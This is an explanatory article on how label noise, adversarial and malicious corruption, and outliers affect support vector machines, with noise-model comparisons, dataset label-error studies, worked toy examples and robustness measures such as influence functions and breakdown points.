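# Large-margin classifiers trained on corrupted data: how the damage happens and which defences work

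## Large-margin classifiers and the nominal distribution

A large-margin classifier is a machine-learning method that sorts examples into two classes using a boundary placed as far as possible from the training examples on either side. The best known is the support vector machine (SVM), which took its present form in 1995. People have used SVMs to read handwritten digits, sort documents and interpret sensor signals.

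Large-margin classifiers rely on their training examples resembling the data they will later classify. Often some examples do not, perhaps because a clerk typed the wrong label, an instrument recorded wrong values, or somebody planted them on purpose. Such examples can move the decision boundary and cause more mistakes on clean data. The number of extra mistakes depends on the kind of corruption and on details of the method that seem harmless when the data are clean.

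### The support vector machine

Describe each example by a list of numbers, its feature vector x, and by a label y that equals +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b

from a weight vector w and an offset b, and predicts the sign of the score. The points with f(x) = 0 form the boundary: a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in general. The product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and |f(x)|/‖w‖ is the distance from x to the boundary. The margin γ is the smallest such distance among the correctly classified examples. It depends on units (multiply every feature by ten and the margin grows tenfold), so a margin means something only beside a stated feature scale.

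If the two classes can be separated by a hyperplane, infinitely many hyperplanes separate them. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) starts from the one with the largest margin. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so we can scale them so that the nearest examples have y·f(x) = 1, where f(x) = w·x + b. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing ½‖w‖².

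Real data seldom separate so neatly. The natural fallback is the hyperplane with the fewest training errors, but finding it is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. Cortes and Vapnik therefore replaced the number of errors with the total size of the violations. The usual measure of a violation is now the hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − y·f(x)).

An example with y·f(x) = 2 costs nothing, one with 0.4 costs 0.6, and one with −3 costs 4. The soft-margin SVM minimises

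½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ)).

This objective is convex, so a computer can find its global minimum. Its drawback is that the hinge loss grows without bound as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, whereas an error count weights every mistake equally.

The constant C sets the trade-off between a wide margin and small violations. Suppose there is a single feature, with two negative examples at −2, two positive ones at 2, and a stray positive example at −1. For any C from 0.1 to 0.5, minimising the objective puts the boundary at 0 with a margin of 2, and the stray example is on the wrong side. As C rises from 0.5 to 2, the boundary moves left. From C = 2 upwards it stays at −1.5, where it separates all five examples with a margin of only 0.5. The large C is right if the stray example is genuine and the small C is right if its label is a typing error, but the objective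 can't be used to determine which is the case.

The solution's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples, w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with each coefficient αᵢ between 0 and C. Examples beyond the margin, with y·f(x) > 1, have αᵢ = 0, so deleting them would not change the solution. For instance, with C above 2, the two positive examples at 2 could be moved to 200 without changing it. The examples with non-zero coefficients are the support vectors. They include every example that violates the margin, with y·f(x) < 1, and each of these has αᵢ = C.

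A straight boundary is often too crude, and kernels allow curved ones. Fitting and prediction use the features only through dot products xᵢ·x, so another similarity function k(xᵢ, x) can replace the dot product. A suitable k equals a dot product in a much larger feature space, but evaluating it doesn't require computing the features in that space. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²), is the standard example. It equals 1 when the points coincide, and with σ = 1 it falls to 0.37 at distance 1 and to about 0.0001 at distance 3. The score becomes f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b, a weighted vote of the support vectors in which nearby ones count most.

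### The distribution that counts

Once some training examples are bad, it is no longer obvious what "accurate" should mean. A classifier can fit a corrupted training set very well and be useless. Xie, Nasrabadi and Hero (2016), in *Robust training on approximated minimal-entropy set*, separate the distribution that produced the training data from the nominal distribution, meaning the uncorrupted distribution of examples on which the classifier should perform well. The quantity of interest is the clean error:

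clean error = probability that sign f(x) ≠ y, for (x, y) drawn from the nominal distribution.

*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) also defines robustness by accuracy on noise-free data. A learning method is robust to label noise if it has the same accuracy on noise-free test data whether it is trained on noisy or noise-free data. This standard is demanding because it allows no loss of accuracy.

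Xie and colleagues sort learning problems by where the corruption sits:

| | Clean training set | Corrupted training set |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean test set** | Ordinary supervised learning | Robust classification and training |
| **Corrupted test set** | Anomaly detection | Domain adaptation and transfer learning |

The problem of large-margin classifiers on corrupted data belongs in the top right cell. This situation is common in practice, when collecting enough clean training data would cost too much but the goal is still to classify clean data. Anomaly detection learns from clean data what normal examples look like, then flags unusual new examples. Domain adaptation deals with corruption in both the training data and the data the classifier will actually meet, possibly at different rates, and aims for accuracy on the latter.

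### Where corruption comes from, and how much there is

Xie and colleagues considered unattended sensors, such as acoustic sensors left in a field to detect footsteps. Such a sensor can fail outright, or strong noise can mask the signal. The researchers also list mis-recorded values and data from an environment other than the intended one as anomalies. Labels can be wrong too, because annotators tire, misread instructions or face overlapping categories. When a spam filter learns from its users' reports, some of those users may be spammers.

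Until recently, most estimates of label error rested on samples. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a complete count for one large dataset. RVL-CDIP holds 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, most of them decades old and made public through litigation against American tobacco companies. Seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years checking every label, and a project lead reviewed each doubtful one. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabelled pages fit no category, more than a third belong in another category, and the rest fit two or more. The error rate ranges from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The errors also follow a pattern, since 84% of the "letters" that received a new label are memos.

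Larson and Leach then trained linear SVMs on the original labels and again on the corrected ones. One SVM used only the words on the page; the other added image features from a pretrained neural network. Restated as error rates, the results are:

| Features | Test pages | Error after training on original labels | Error after training on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | RVL-CDIP, corrected labels | 8.8% | 6.6% |
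| Words and image | RVL-CDIP, corrected labels | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| Words | Other sources | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Words and image | Other sources | 10.2% | 2.7% |

With roughly one training label in ten wrong, the clean error on RVL-CDIP's own pages rises by only 2.2 or 2.3 percentage points, so the SVMs are fairly robust to the corruption there. On pages from other sources, the same bad labels raise one SVM's error by 1.1 points and the other's by 7.5, nearly quadrupling it. The corruption rate alone therefore predicts little about the damage. The comparison is slightly confounded because the corrected training set omits pages that had no valid single label, so the gain reflects removal as well as relabelling. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

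Even on test data similar to its training data, the words-only SVM did not fully tolerate label errors. When trained on the original labels, it learned the mistakes as part of the task. On the 1,166 test pages whose label the review changed, it predicted the old, wrong label 57% of the time and the corrected one 35% of the time.

Test sets have the same defects, which makes clean error hard to measure. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the validation images of ImageNet-1k, the most widely used benchmark in image recognition, and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports 11.1% after excluding images on which the annotators were unsure, and 0.8% for the test set of CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of everyday objects. The incorrect labels are also concentrated where they distort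 the measurement most. Among the ImageNet images that all 66 of Guo's conventionally trained classifiers got wrong, 61% had an incorrect label.

Scoring against such labels can make a classifier look worse or better than it is. The words-only SVM has an error rate of 11.1% on RVL-CDIP's original test labels and 8.8% on the corrected test set. LayoutLMv3, a neural network and the most accurate model that Larson and Leach trained, looks slightly better on the original labels than on the corrected ones, because it reproduces more of the original labelling mistakes.

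### What a margin protects against

One could reasonably expect a large-margin classifier to withstand bad data, because its boundary depends only on the support vectors. These may be few, so most training examples could shift without changing the boundary. Cortes and Vapnik cite a theorem that links having few support vectors to accuracy. For training sets that the hyperplane separates without error, the expected error on a new example is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. They report that this ratio can be as low as 0.03 on a real problem.

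However, the bound applies to new examples from the same distribution as the training set. If that distribution is corrupted, the bound covers error on corrupted examples and does not cover error on clean ones.

The margin also protects against small disturbances, because an example at distance γ from the boundary keeps its predicted class under any shift shorter than γ. In *Learning properties of Support Vector Machines*, Buhot and Gordon (1998) used statistical physics to calculate the effect of random disturbances. For a linear SVM with margin κ and small Gaussian disturbances of size Δ, the share of training examples misclassified falls like exp(−κ²/2Δ²). With a margin of zero, more than a quarter are misclassified, however small the disturbance. But Buhot and Gordon disturb the examples *after* training. Corruption before training affects the boundary itself, and a wide margin does not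 help if the boundary is in the wrong place.

Sparseness is also an unreliable defence, because the support vectors are not a random selection of the training set. Suppose a negative example is labelled positive and lies deep among the other negatives. Unless the boundary bends around it, y·f(x) is below 1, so the example becomes a support vector with the maximum weight C, while many of the correct examples around it get weight zero. In *Active Cleaning of Label Noise*, Ekambaram, Fefilatyev and colleagues (2016) found that about 99% of the mislabelled examples in two character-recognition datasets became support vectors of an ordinary two-class SVM. They used this to pick out examples for a human to check.

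Corrupted labels also increase the number of support vectors. Steinwart (2003) proved in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines* that, with a Gaussian kernel and under mild conditions, the share of training examples that are support vectors tends to twice the Bayes risk, the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the distribution behind the training data. Suppose the nominal classes do not overlap, but each training label flips with probability η, the corruption rate (below one half). No classifier can predict the flips, so the Bayes risk of the training distribution is η and the share of support vectors tends to 2η.

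The factor of two comes from the hinge loss. A classifier that scores every example exactly +1 or −1, matching its true class, loses 0 on a correct label and 2 on a flipped one, or 2η on average. In Steinwart's scaling, the coefficients αᵢ must add up to at least the average loss and none can exceed 1/n, so at least a fraction 2η of the n examples must have non-zero coefficients. With η = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this gives about 2,000 support vectors, roughly half of them mislabelled. *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) reports similar behaviour in experiments on small datasets, where the hinge-loss SVM kept noticeably more support vectors and lost accuracy as the injected label noise rose.

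Many mislabelled support vectors need not ruin the boundary, however, since correctly labelled neighbours can outweigh them. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) proved that, under certain conditions on the noise and the data, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel satisfies the same bound on its rate of convergence with imperfect labels as with perfect ones. Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, count the SVM among the standard methods that perform poorly under label noise. Both statements can be true, because the theorem applies to a flexible kernel, a growing supply of data and label errors that obey restrictions, particularly where the two classes are nearly equally likely. It does not cover a linear SVM trained on a few hundred examples, some of which an opponent chose.

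## Kinds of corruption in a training set

A guarantee that an SVM tolerates random label errors does not cover data that an opponent has edited, so theorists specify a corruption model before they prove anything. These models differ in what the corrupter can change, what it sees beforehand, and whether it can choose which examples to corrupt. The same mathematics also describes accidental corruption, such as errors from a tired annotator or a faulty cable.

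A toy problem shows the differences. The nominal distribution draws a single feature x uniformly between −5 and 5, and the correct label is the sign of x. Ten clean examples fall at −4.5, −3.5 and so on up to 4.5, and the corruption rate η is 0.2, or two examples in ten on average. If only the positive examples at 0.5 and 1.5 are mislabelled as negative, a boundary at 2 fits every training label, so the training set looks clean. A classifier with that boundary has a clean error of 20%, because a fifth of the nominal distribution lies between 0 and 2.

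### Models that change only labels

In the simplest model, symmetric label noise, every label flips independently with the same probability η. This rate must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates the model with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. The official sometimes misses a smuggler's contraband, or accuses an ordinary traveller after someone else has hidden contraband in their luggage. In the toy problem, 11% of samples contain no wrong labels and 12% contain four or more. The damaging pattern, in which only the labels of the examples at 0.5 and 1.5 flip, has probability 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or 0.7%.

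Class-dependent noise has one flip probability for positive examples and another for negative ones, both below one half. For example, an official who misses 40% of smugglers but never accuses an innocent traveller produces flip probabilities of 0.4 and 0. At those rates, the toy dataset still has two wrong labels on average, but they are all on the right-hand side. The damaging pattern then has a probability of 3.5%.

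Under Massart noise, the flip probability η(x) can vary from example to example but never exceeds a fixed bound below one half. This suits annotators who err mostly on borderline cases. If labels flip with probability 0.35 within a distance of 2 from the boundary and 0.1 elsewhere, the average rate is again 0.2, and the damaging pattern has probability 2.8%. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) uses almost the same model, but only requires each flip probability to be below one half, with no common bound.

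Under all of these random models, the correct label remains the more probable one at every x, so a majority vote over many independent labels for the same x could recover it.

Adversarial label noise removes that safeguard, because the adversary may flip some labels with certainty. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) defines two versions. Under *agnostic noise*, the adversary commits in advance to a labelling rule that differs from the correct rule with probability at most η, and the training labels follow that rule. Under *nasty classification noise*, the adversary sees the whole clean sample before picking which labels to flip. In the toy problem, an agnostic adversary can commit to the rule "positive only above 2". The damaging pattern, which has a 0.7% chance of occurring under symmetric noise, then occurs every time, and even a million more examples would not correct the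 boundary.

Seeing the sample before corrupting it helps the adversary little. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proved that adversaries that see the sample and those that don't are equivalent for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. Blanc and Valiant have since extended the equivalence to all algorithms, with polynomially more data and computing time.

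Results on agnostic noise need careful reading because researchers measure error in two ways. Blanc points out that a classifier can be compared with the correct labels, which gives the clean error, or with the adversary's labels. The boundary at 2 has a clean error of 20% but zero error against the adversary's labels.

### Models that change whole examples

Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, and Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied how much of it a learner can tolerate. Each training example is a clean draw from the nominal distribution with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, an adversary supplies an example with any features and any label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the nominal distribution, the corruption rate η and the internal state of the learning algorithm, but it does not know future draws and cannot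 choose which examples to replace. Kearns and Li also meant the model to cover accidental errors, such as hardware faults, which may be rare but can corrupt data unpredictably, so they preferred to assume nothing about what an error looks like.

Suppose the toy examples at −3.5 and 3.5 are randomly selected for the adversary to replace. The adversary can put negative examples at 0.5 and 1.5, but the correct positive examples remain there too. Boundaries at 0 and 2 now make two training errors each, so they tie on training error. The adversary could instead put both bad examples at 1,000, since the model allows any feature values.

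In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999), Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz let the adversary see all n clean examples and replace ones of its choice with arbitrary examples. The number of replacements must follow the binomial distribution with parameters n and η. A common variant allows a fixed number, ηn rounded down. In the toy problem, the adversary can replace the positive examples at 0.5 and 1.5 with negative ones at the same places. This produces the damaging pattern without contradictory labels that might reveal the corruption.

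Terminology varies between papers. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) calls nasty noise "contamination", and it is also known as "strong contamination" or "bounded contamination". *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025) calls malicious noise "possibly the strongest noise", although nasty noise is stronger. Poisoning attacks can resemble either model, depending on whether the attacker can only add examples or can also remove them.

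Statisticians more often use Huber's mixture, in which the training examples are independent draws from

(1 − η)·P_nominal + η·Q.

The adversary picks the distribution Q in advance, without seeing any data. If Q puts all its weight on a negative example at x = 1, about two of the ten toy examples will be copies of it, and the rest will be clean draws.

Total-variation noise gives the adversary more freedom. The adversary can move up to a share η of the nominal distribution's probability, taking it from wherever this does the most damage. *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (2022) describes this as nasty noise with an adversary who must commit before seeing the sample, and notes that it is often called distributional shift.

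### Which models are stronger

| Model | What may change | What the adversary sees first | Choice of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric flips | Labels | Nothing | None |
| Class-dependent flips | Labels | The correct class | Only through the rate for each class |
| Massart noise | Labels | Features and correct class | Only through the rate for each example |
| Agnostic noise | Labels | The nominal distribution | Yes, by region |
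| Nasty classification noise | Labels | The whole clean sample | Yes |
| Huber's mixture | Features and labels | The nominal distribution | None |
| Malicious noise | Features and labels | The nominal distribution and earlier examples | None |
| Total-variation noise | Features and labels | The nominal distribution | Yes, by region |
| Nasty noise | Features and labels | The whole clean sample | Yes |

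Among the models that change only labels, each model in the table includes those above it, provided that η means the highest flip probability for the random models. Among the others, Huber's mixture is the weakest, and nasty noise includes every other model in the table. A malicious adversary can imitate Huber's mixture by drawing from Q whenever it supplies an example, and a nasty adversary can imitate a malicious one by choosing at random which examples to replace.

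Random label flips are also a case of Huber's mixture. If no flip probability exceeds η, every example keeps its correct label with probability at least 1 − η, which is all the mixture requires. This means η must cover the highest flip probability, not just the average. The class-dependent noise in the toy problem has an average rate of 0.2, but it flips 40% of the positive labels, so a Huber mixture needs η = 0.4 to cover it.

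Neither malicious noise nor adversarial label noise is strictly stronger than the other. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*, explain that adversarial label noise cannot change the distribution of the features, whereas a malicious adversary can add bad examples but cannot remove good ones. An adversary who can only change labels therefore cannot place an example at 1,000, and a malicious adversary cannot remove the correct examples between 0 and 2 at any noise rate below 1.

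The kind of noise affects the choice of algorithm. Blanc proved that if a classifier may randomise its predictions, then on some problems no single algorithm achieves the lowest possible clean error under both malicious and agnostic noise, even with unlimited data. For classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, minimising the number of training errors is optimal under malicious, agnostic and nasty noise, though it is usually too slow to carry out.

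### Is nasty noise harder than malicious noise?

Nasty noise is by definition at least as hard as malicious noise, but until recently nobody had studied in general how much harder it is. Blanc, Huang and colleagues answered this question for polynomial-time algorithms in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2026), first released in November 2025. The question matters little without a time limit, because an exhaustive search for the classifier with the fewest training errors achieves a clean error proportional to η under either model.

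The answer depends on what the algorithm may assume about the features. If it has to work for every feature distribution, the two models are essentially equivalent. Suppose an efficient algorithm achieves clean error ε under malicious noise at rate η. Then another efficient algorithm achieves a clean error of at most

1.01 · (ε(1 − η) + η)

under nasty noise at the same rate. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.12, for example, the new bound is 21%.

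The toy problem shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a nasty adversary deletes the clean examples between 0 and 2 and adds bad ones elsewhere. The remaining clean examples look like an ordinary sample from a different nominal distribution, one that never produces an x between 0 and 2. An algorithm that tolerates malicious noise on every distribution therefore has error at most ε on this one. At worst, it also misclassifies every point in the missing region, which has probability η. The rest has probability 1 − η, so the total error is at most ε(1 − η) + η.

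The adversary's other advantage is seeing the whole sample. The new algorithm counters this by training on a random subset of a much larger dataset, so the adversary cannot know which examples will be used. This takes a lot of data, since the proof's bound on the size of the larger dataset grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. Blanc later proved that the extra error in the formula is unavoidable in general, apart from the factor of 1.01.

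The equivalence between malicious and nasty noise fails when the algorithm may rely on one known feature distribution. Blanc and colleagues show this by assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them. For any factor r, say 1,000, there is then a learning problem that an efficient algorithm solves to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

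The construction stores an encoded secret key in the labels of some of the examples, and a learner needs the key to predict the rest. A malicious adversary can contradict a correct example but cannot remove it. The learner then receives both labels, as at 0.5 and 1.5 in the toy problem, and can identify that bit of the encoded key as unreliable. A nasty adversary can change the bit undetected. The key can still be decoded after many bits are lost, but its codewords contain so few 1s that a nasty adversary can change them all to 0s and erase the key.

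An earlier paper, *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021), attributed the nasty adversary's extra power to its ability to inspect all the clean examples before deciding which to replace. The new proofs show that inspection by itself only increases the amount of data the learner needs. The large gap comes from the adversary's ability to remove good examples.

For some algorithms, the gap between tolerating malicious noise and tolerating nasty noise is small even on a known distribution. Suppose that adding the pair (x, +1) and (x, −1) to the training set never changes an algorithm's output. If that algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then for any constant c below one half, an efficient algorithm exists that tolerates nasty noise at rate cη. The factor of two arises because a malicious adversary can use one bad example to cancel a good one and a second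 to add something new. An SVM lacks this property because a contradictory pair adds a hinge loss of 2 when |f(x)| ≤ 1 and 1 + |f(x)| otherwise, which discourages confident scores at x. Deleting contradictory pairs before training would give the SVM the property.

The first proof suggests that guarantees for large-margin classifiers should carry over from malicious to nasty noise if they assume only a margin, because deleting examples cannot reduce the margin of those that remain. Guarantees that assume Gaussian features may not carry over, because the remaining examples may no longer be Gaussian. The huge gap may be rare in practice, though. Blanc and colleagues describe their problem as artificial and leave open when natural problems have a large gap. Linear classifiers with Gaussian features do not have one, since Diakonikolas and colleagues had already found an efficient algorithm for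 them whose clean error under nasty noise is proportional to η.

### What does not count as corruption

Overlap between the classes can produce the same training data as wrong labels. In the Massart example, 35% of labels near the boundary and 10% of the others are on the "wrong" side. Annotators may have made mistakes, or those examples may belong to the other class. Manwani and Sastry treat the two cases alike by counting as noise any label that differs from the best possible classifier's. The best boundary is 0 in both cases, but its clean error is zero if the labels are wrong and 20% if the classes overlap. The training set alone isn't enough to tell which is true, so someone has to check how the labels arose.

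Rare but valid examples can be mistaken for label errors. If 1% of the nominal distribution consisted of positive examples near −4, they would look mislabelled, and deleting them would corrupt the training set. Kearns and Li remark that a classifier can ignore extremely unlikely examples because they contribute a negligible amount of error. This is true of clean error, which weights mistakes by how often they occur, but ignoring rare examples defeats the purpose of a screening test if they are the patients it is meant to find.

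Changes to test inputs are also a separate problem. Shifting a test example from 0.5 to −0.1 causes a wrong prediction even when the classifier's training data and boundary are both correct.

### A sensor that fails only in rain

Suppose a microphone in a field detects footsteps and fails whenever it rains, which is 20% of the time. The errors depend on the example, although nobody causes them deliberately. The right model of this corruption depends on what the microphone is used for.

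If the microphone only supplied labels, for instance for pictures from a camera, the features are intact. A microphone that gives the wrong label 30% of the time in rain produces flip probabilities of at most 0.3, which is within the limit for Massart noise. If it always reports "no footsteps" in rain and the pictures show the rain, every rainy picture of a walker has the wrong label. This exceeds the Massart limit but fits adversarial label noise, with a rate equal to the share of such pictures in the training set.

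Models of label noise fit badly if the microphone supplied the features. Manwani and Sastry suggest treating an error in the features as a label error, because the example appears at the wrong point x′ with a label that belonged to x. But the observed features then follow a different distribution, as Angluin and Laird had warned about examples sent over a noisy line, and the guarantee applies to error on that distribution instead of the true one. *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability* (Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon, 2001) analyses random errors in the features directly, but it draws them from one fixed distribution, whereas here the errors depend on the weather.

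Huber's mixture, with η = 0.2 and Q as whatever the broken microphone records, does not fit this case. It requires the other 80% of examples to be draws from the nominal distribution, but these are draws from dry weather only. If the toy examples between 0 and 2 are faint footsteps on wet ground, and the microphone records −3 whenever it rains, the training set never contains a correct example between 0 and 2. Malicious noise cannot produce such a training set either, because it corrupts every clean example with the same probability.

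Nasty noise allows good examples to disappear, so it can model the failures caused by rain, with one adjustment. Rain comes in spells, so the number of failures varies more than a binomial distribution allows. Total-variation noise does not quite fit for the same reason, since it assumes independent draws. Kearns and Li mention "error bursts" from equipment that malfunctions repeatedly for a short time, and propose letting the adversary modify a fixed fraction of the sample. That version works if η is at least the rainy fraction of the actual training set, which could be far above 0.2 after a wet month. The resulting guarantee is pessimistic, because the values recorded in rain are not chosen to do the most damage, and an analyst could easily spot a long run of identical readings.

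The right model of corruption also depends on the conditions in which people will use the classifier. If they will use it only in dry weather, the nominal distribution contains no rainy examples, and Huber's mixture fits except for the spells. If they will use it in rain with a working microphone, discarding the failed readings leaves examples that are correct but have the wrong mix of weather, which is a case of covariate shift. If the same faulty microphone will supply the inputs, the test data are corrupted too, and the task becomes domain adaptation.

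## How a few bad examples move the boundary

However the data was corrupted, a bad training example affects a trained SVM only through its own term in the weighted sum w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. This sum limits how far one example can move the boundary. In a linear classifier the limit grows with the example's distance from the origin, while with a Gaussian kernel it doesn't depend on where the example lies.

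### The pull of a single example

Setting the derivative of the SVM objective to zero gives the weighted sum w = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ. The derivative of ½‖w‖² is w, and each example contributes −αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ is C times the steepness of the hinge loss at that example. The steepness is 1 for margin violations and 0 beyond the margin. On the margin, where y·f(x) = 1, the loss has a kink and the steepness can take any value from 0 to 1, so αᵢ always lies between 0 and C.

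In this balance of forces, each example pulls w in the direction yᵢxᵢ with force αᵢ‖xᵢ‖, which cannot exceed C‖xᵢ‖. A mislabelled example deep inside the other class pulls with this maximum force, so one twice as far from the origin pulls twice as hard.

The force a mislabelled example exerts on an SVM's boundary depends on the slope of the hinge loss, which never exceeds 1, and on the length of the example's feature vector, ‖x‖. Two mislabelled examples with losses of 2 and 200 therefore pull equally hard if their feature vectors have the same length. So the unbounded size of the loss does not itself explain the SVM's fragility, although Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014) blame it in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, and Asimit, Kyriakou and colleagues (2021) mention the same criticism in *Robust Classification via Support Vector Machines*. The SVM is fragile because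 the slope never drops back to zero, however badly the example is misclassified, and because the force grows with ‖x‖. Bounded losses fix the first problem by letting the slope fall to zero.

### One outlier against twenty clean examples

Suppose the training set has ten positive examples at x = 1 and ten negative ones at x = −1. The classifier is f(x) = wx, with no offset, and C = 0.1. Every clean example has y·f(x) = w, so the objective is ½w² + 2·max(0, 1 − w), which is smallest at w = 1. The clean examples can pull w upward with a total force of up to 20 × 0.1 = 2, but keeping w at 1 takes only half of that.

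If we add one positive example at x = R but label it negative, its hinge loss is max(0, 1 + wR). The example adds at most 0.1R to the gradient of the training objective with respect to w, which lowers w during training.

| Position R of the bad example | Pull of the clean examples | Pull of the bad example | w | Clean examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bad example | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 20 |
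| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 of 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 20 |
| 15 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 of 20 |
| 19 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0 of 20 |
| 25 | 2 | 2.04 | −0.04 | 20 of 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.01 | −0.01 | 20 of 20 |

Up to R = 10, the clean examples can cancel the force of the bad one, and w does not change. Between R = 10 and R = 20, their force is at its maximum, so w falls as 2 − 0.1R. The boundary is still at 0 and every clean example is still on the correct side, so the change in w does not show up in the clean error. Past R = 20, the sign of w flips and the classifier gets all twenty clean examples wrong. From about R = 20.5 onwards, w equals −1/R, which is just enough to give the bad example the score of −1 required by its label.

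Reducing C does not prevent the flip, because it weakens all 21 pulls equally. The sign changes at R = 20 for every C. Dividing the feature by its largest value doesn't help either, since this shrinks the clean examples along with the outlier. What matters is the ratio of their distances. If a share η of the training set sits at R with the wrong label and the rest sits at distance 1, the sign flips when

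η·R > 1 − η.

One bad example in a thousand would have to be 999 times as far out as the clean ones. Entering a weight in grams instead of kilograms is enough, because it multiplies the value by 1,000. At a corruption rate of 10%, the bad examples only need to be more than nine times as far out.

With an offset b, the damage starts sooner but is less complete. At R = 15 the solution is w = 0.4 and b = −0.6, which puts the boundary at 1.5 and misclassifies all ten positive examples. From R = 19 onwards, w is 0 and the classifier labels everything negative, so its clean error stays at 50%.

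The direction of an outlier's pull matters as much as its strength, and an outlier does the most harm when it pulls directly against the clean examples. If the clean examples have a second feature equal to 0 and the bad example is at (0, 25) instead of (25, 0), it pulls at right angles to them. The SVM can then meet the bad example's margin constraint by tilting the boundary just 2.3 degrees.

### Why a Gaussian kernel limits the pull

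With a kernel, the relevant length is that of the example's feature vector, √k(xᵢ, xᵢ). For the Gaussian kernel this length is always 1, so no example can contribute more than a vector of length C to the weight vector. The size of an example's effect on the score at another point x is αᵢ·k(xᵢ, x), which shrinks as x gets farther from xᵢ.

With the same twenty clean examples and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, the score at x = 1 is 0.98. A bad example at 25 changes that score by less than one part in 10²⁰⁰. The worst place for the bad example is now x = 1, where the clean positive examples are, and even there it only lowers the score to 0.88.

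Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, show the same contrast for regression, where the task is to predict a number. They simulated 101 points along the line y = x, with x between −5 and 5, then added as many as three copies of the point (100, 0). The extra points greatly changed the fit with a linear kernel, while the predictions with a Gaussian kernel remained stable.

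The protection does not extend to regions without clean data. In the classification example, the score at x = 25 is −0.1, so the single bad example decides the label of everything nearby. This is harmless if the nominal distribution never produces such values. Christmann and Steinwart warn against expecting robust predictions from kernel methods where there are few or no training points, because one more point can change the fit there considerably.

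With a linear kernel, each example's influence has the same limit if the features are bounded. Scaling each example to unit length or clipping each feature to a range fixed in advance bounds them.

### Influence and breakdown

Statisticians had measures of sensitivity to bad data long before SVMs existed. The influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced in work published between 1968 and 1974, describes the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at a single point z:

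IF(z; T, P) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)P + εδ_z) − T(P)] / ε.

Here P is the nominal distribution, T(P) is the estimate that unlimited data from P would give, and δ_z is a distribution with all its weight on z. The contaminated data follow Huber's mixture, with a corruption rate that shrinks to zero. *Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function* (Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens, 2008) illustrates the influence function with the mean and the median as estimates of a distribution's centre, when that centre is 0. The influence function of the mean is z, so it grows without bound as z moves away from 0. For the median of a standard normal distribution, its absolute value is at most about 1.25 for any z.

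The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can move its estimate arbitrarily far from the clean value. As *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023) recounts, it is 1/n for least-squares linear regression on n examples, because one outlier is enough. The mean has the same breakdown point, while the median's is one half.

This definition does not suit classifiers well. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) points out that the size of an estimate has little to do with how well it classifies. For example, in an SVM without an offset, setting w = 0 gives an objective value of C·n, so the optimal w must satisfy ½‖w‖² ≤ C·n and can never diverge, whatever the corruption. Yet in the one-outlier example, the classifier gets everything wrong when w is very close to zero.

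Researchers have therefore adapted the definition. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) describes the angular breakdown point, which Zhao and colleagues proposed for linear classifiers in 2018. It is the smallest fraction of corrupted examples that can turn the weight vector 90 degrees or more from the correct one. Replacing one of the twenty clean examples with a bad one beyond R = 19 turns it that far, so the angular breakdown point is 1/20, the lowest possible. Kanamori and colleagues instead measure breakdown by the largest amount of contamination at which the classifier still carries information about the clean data.

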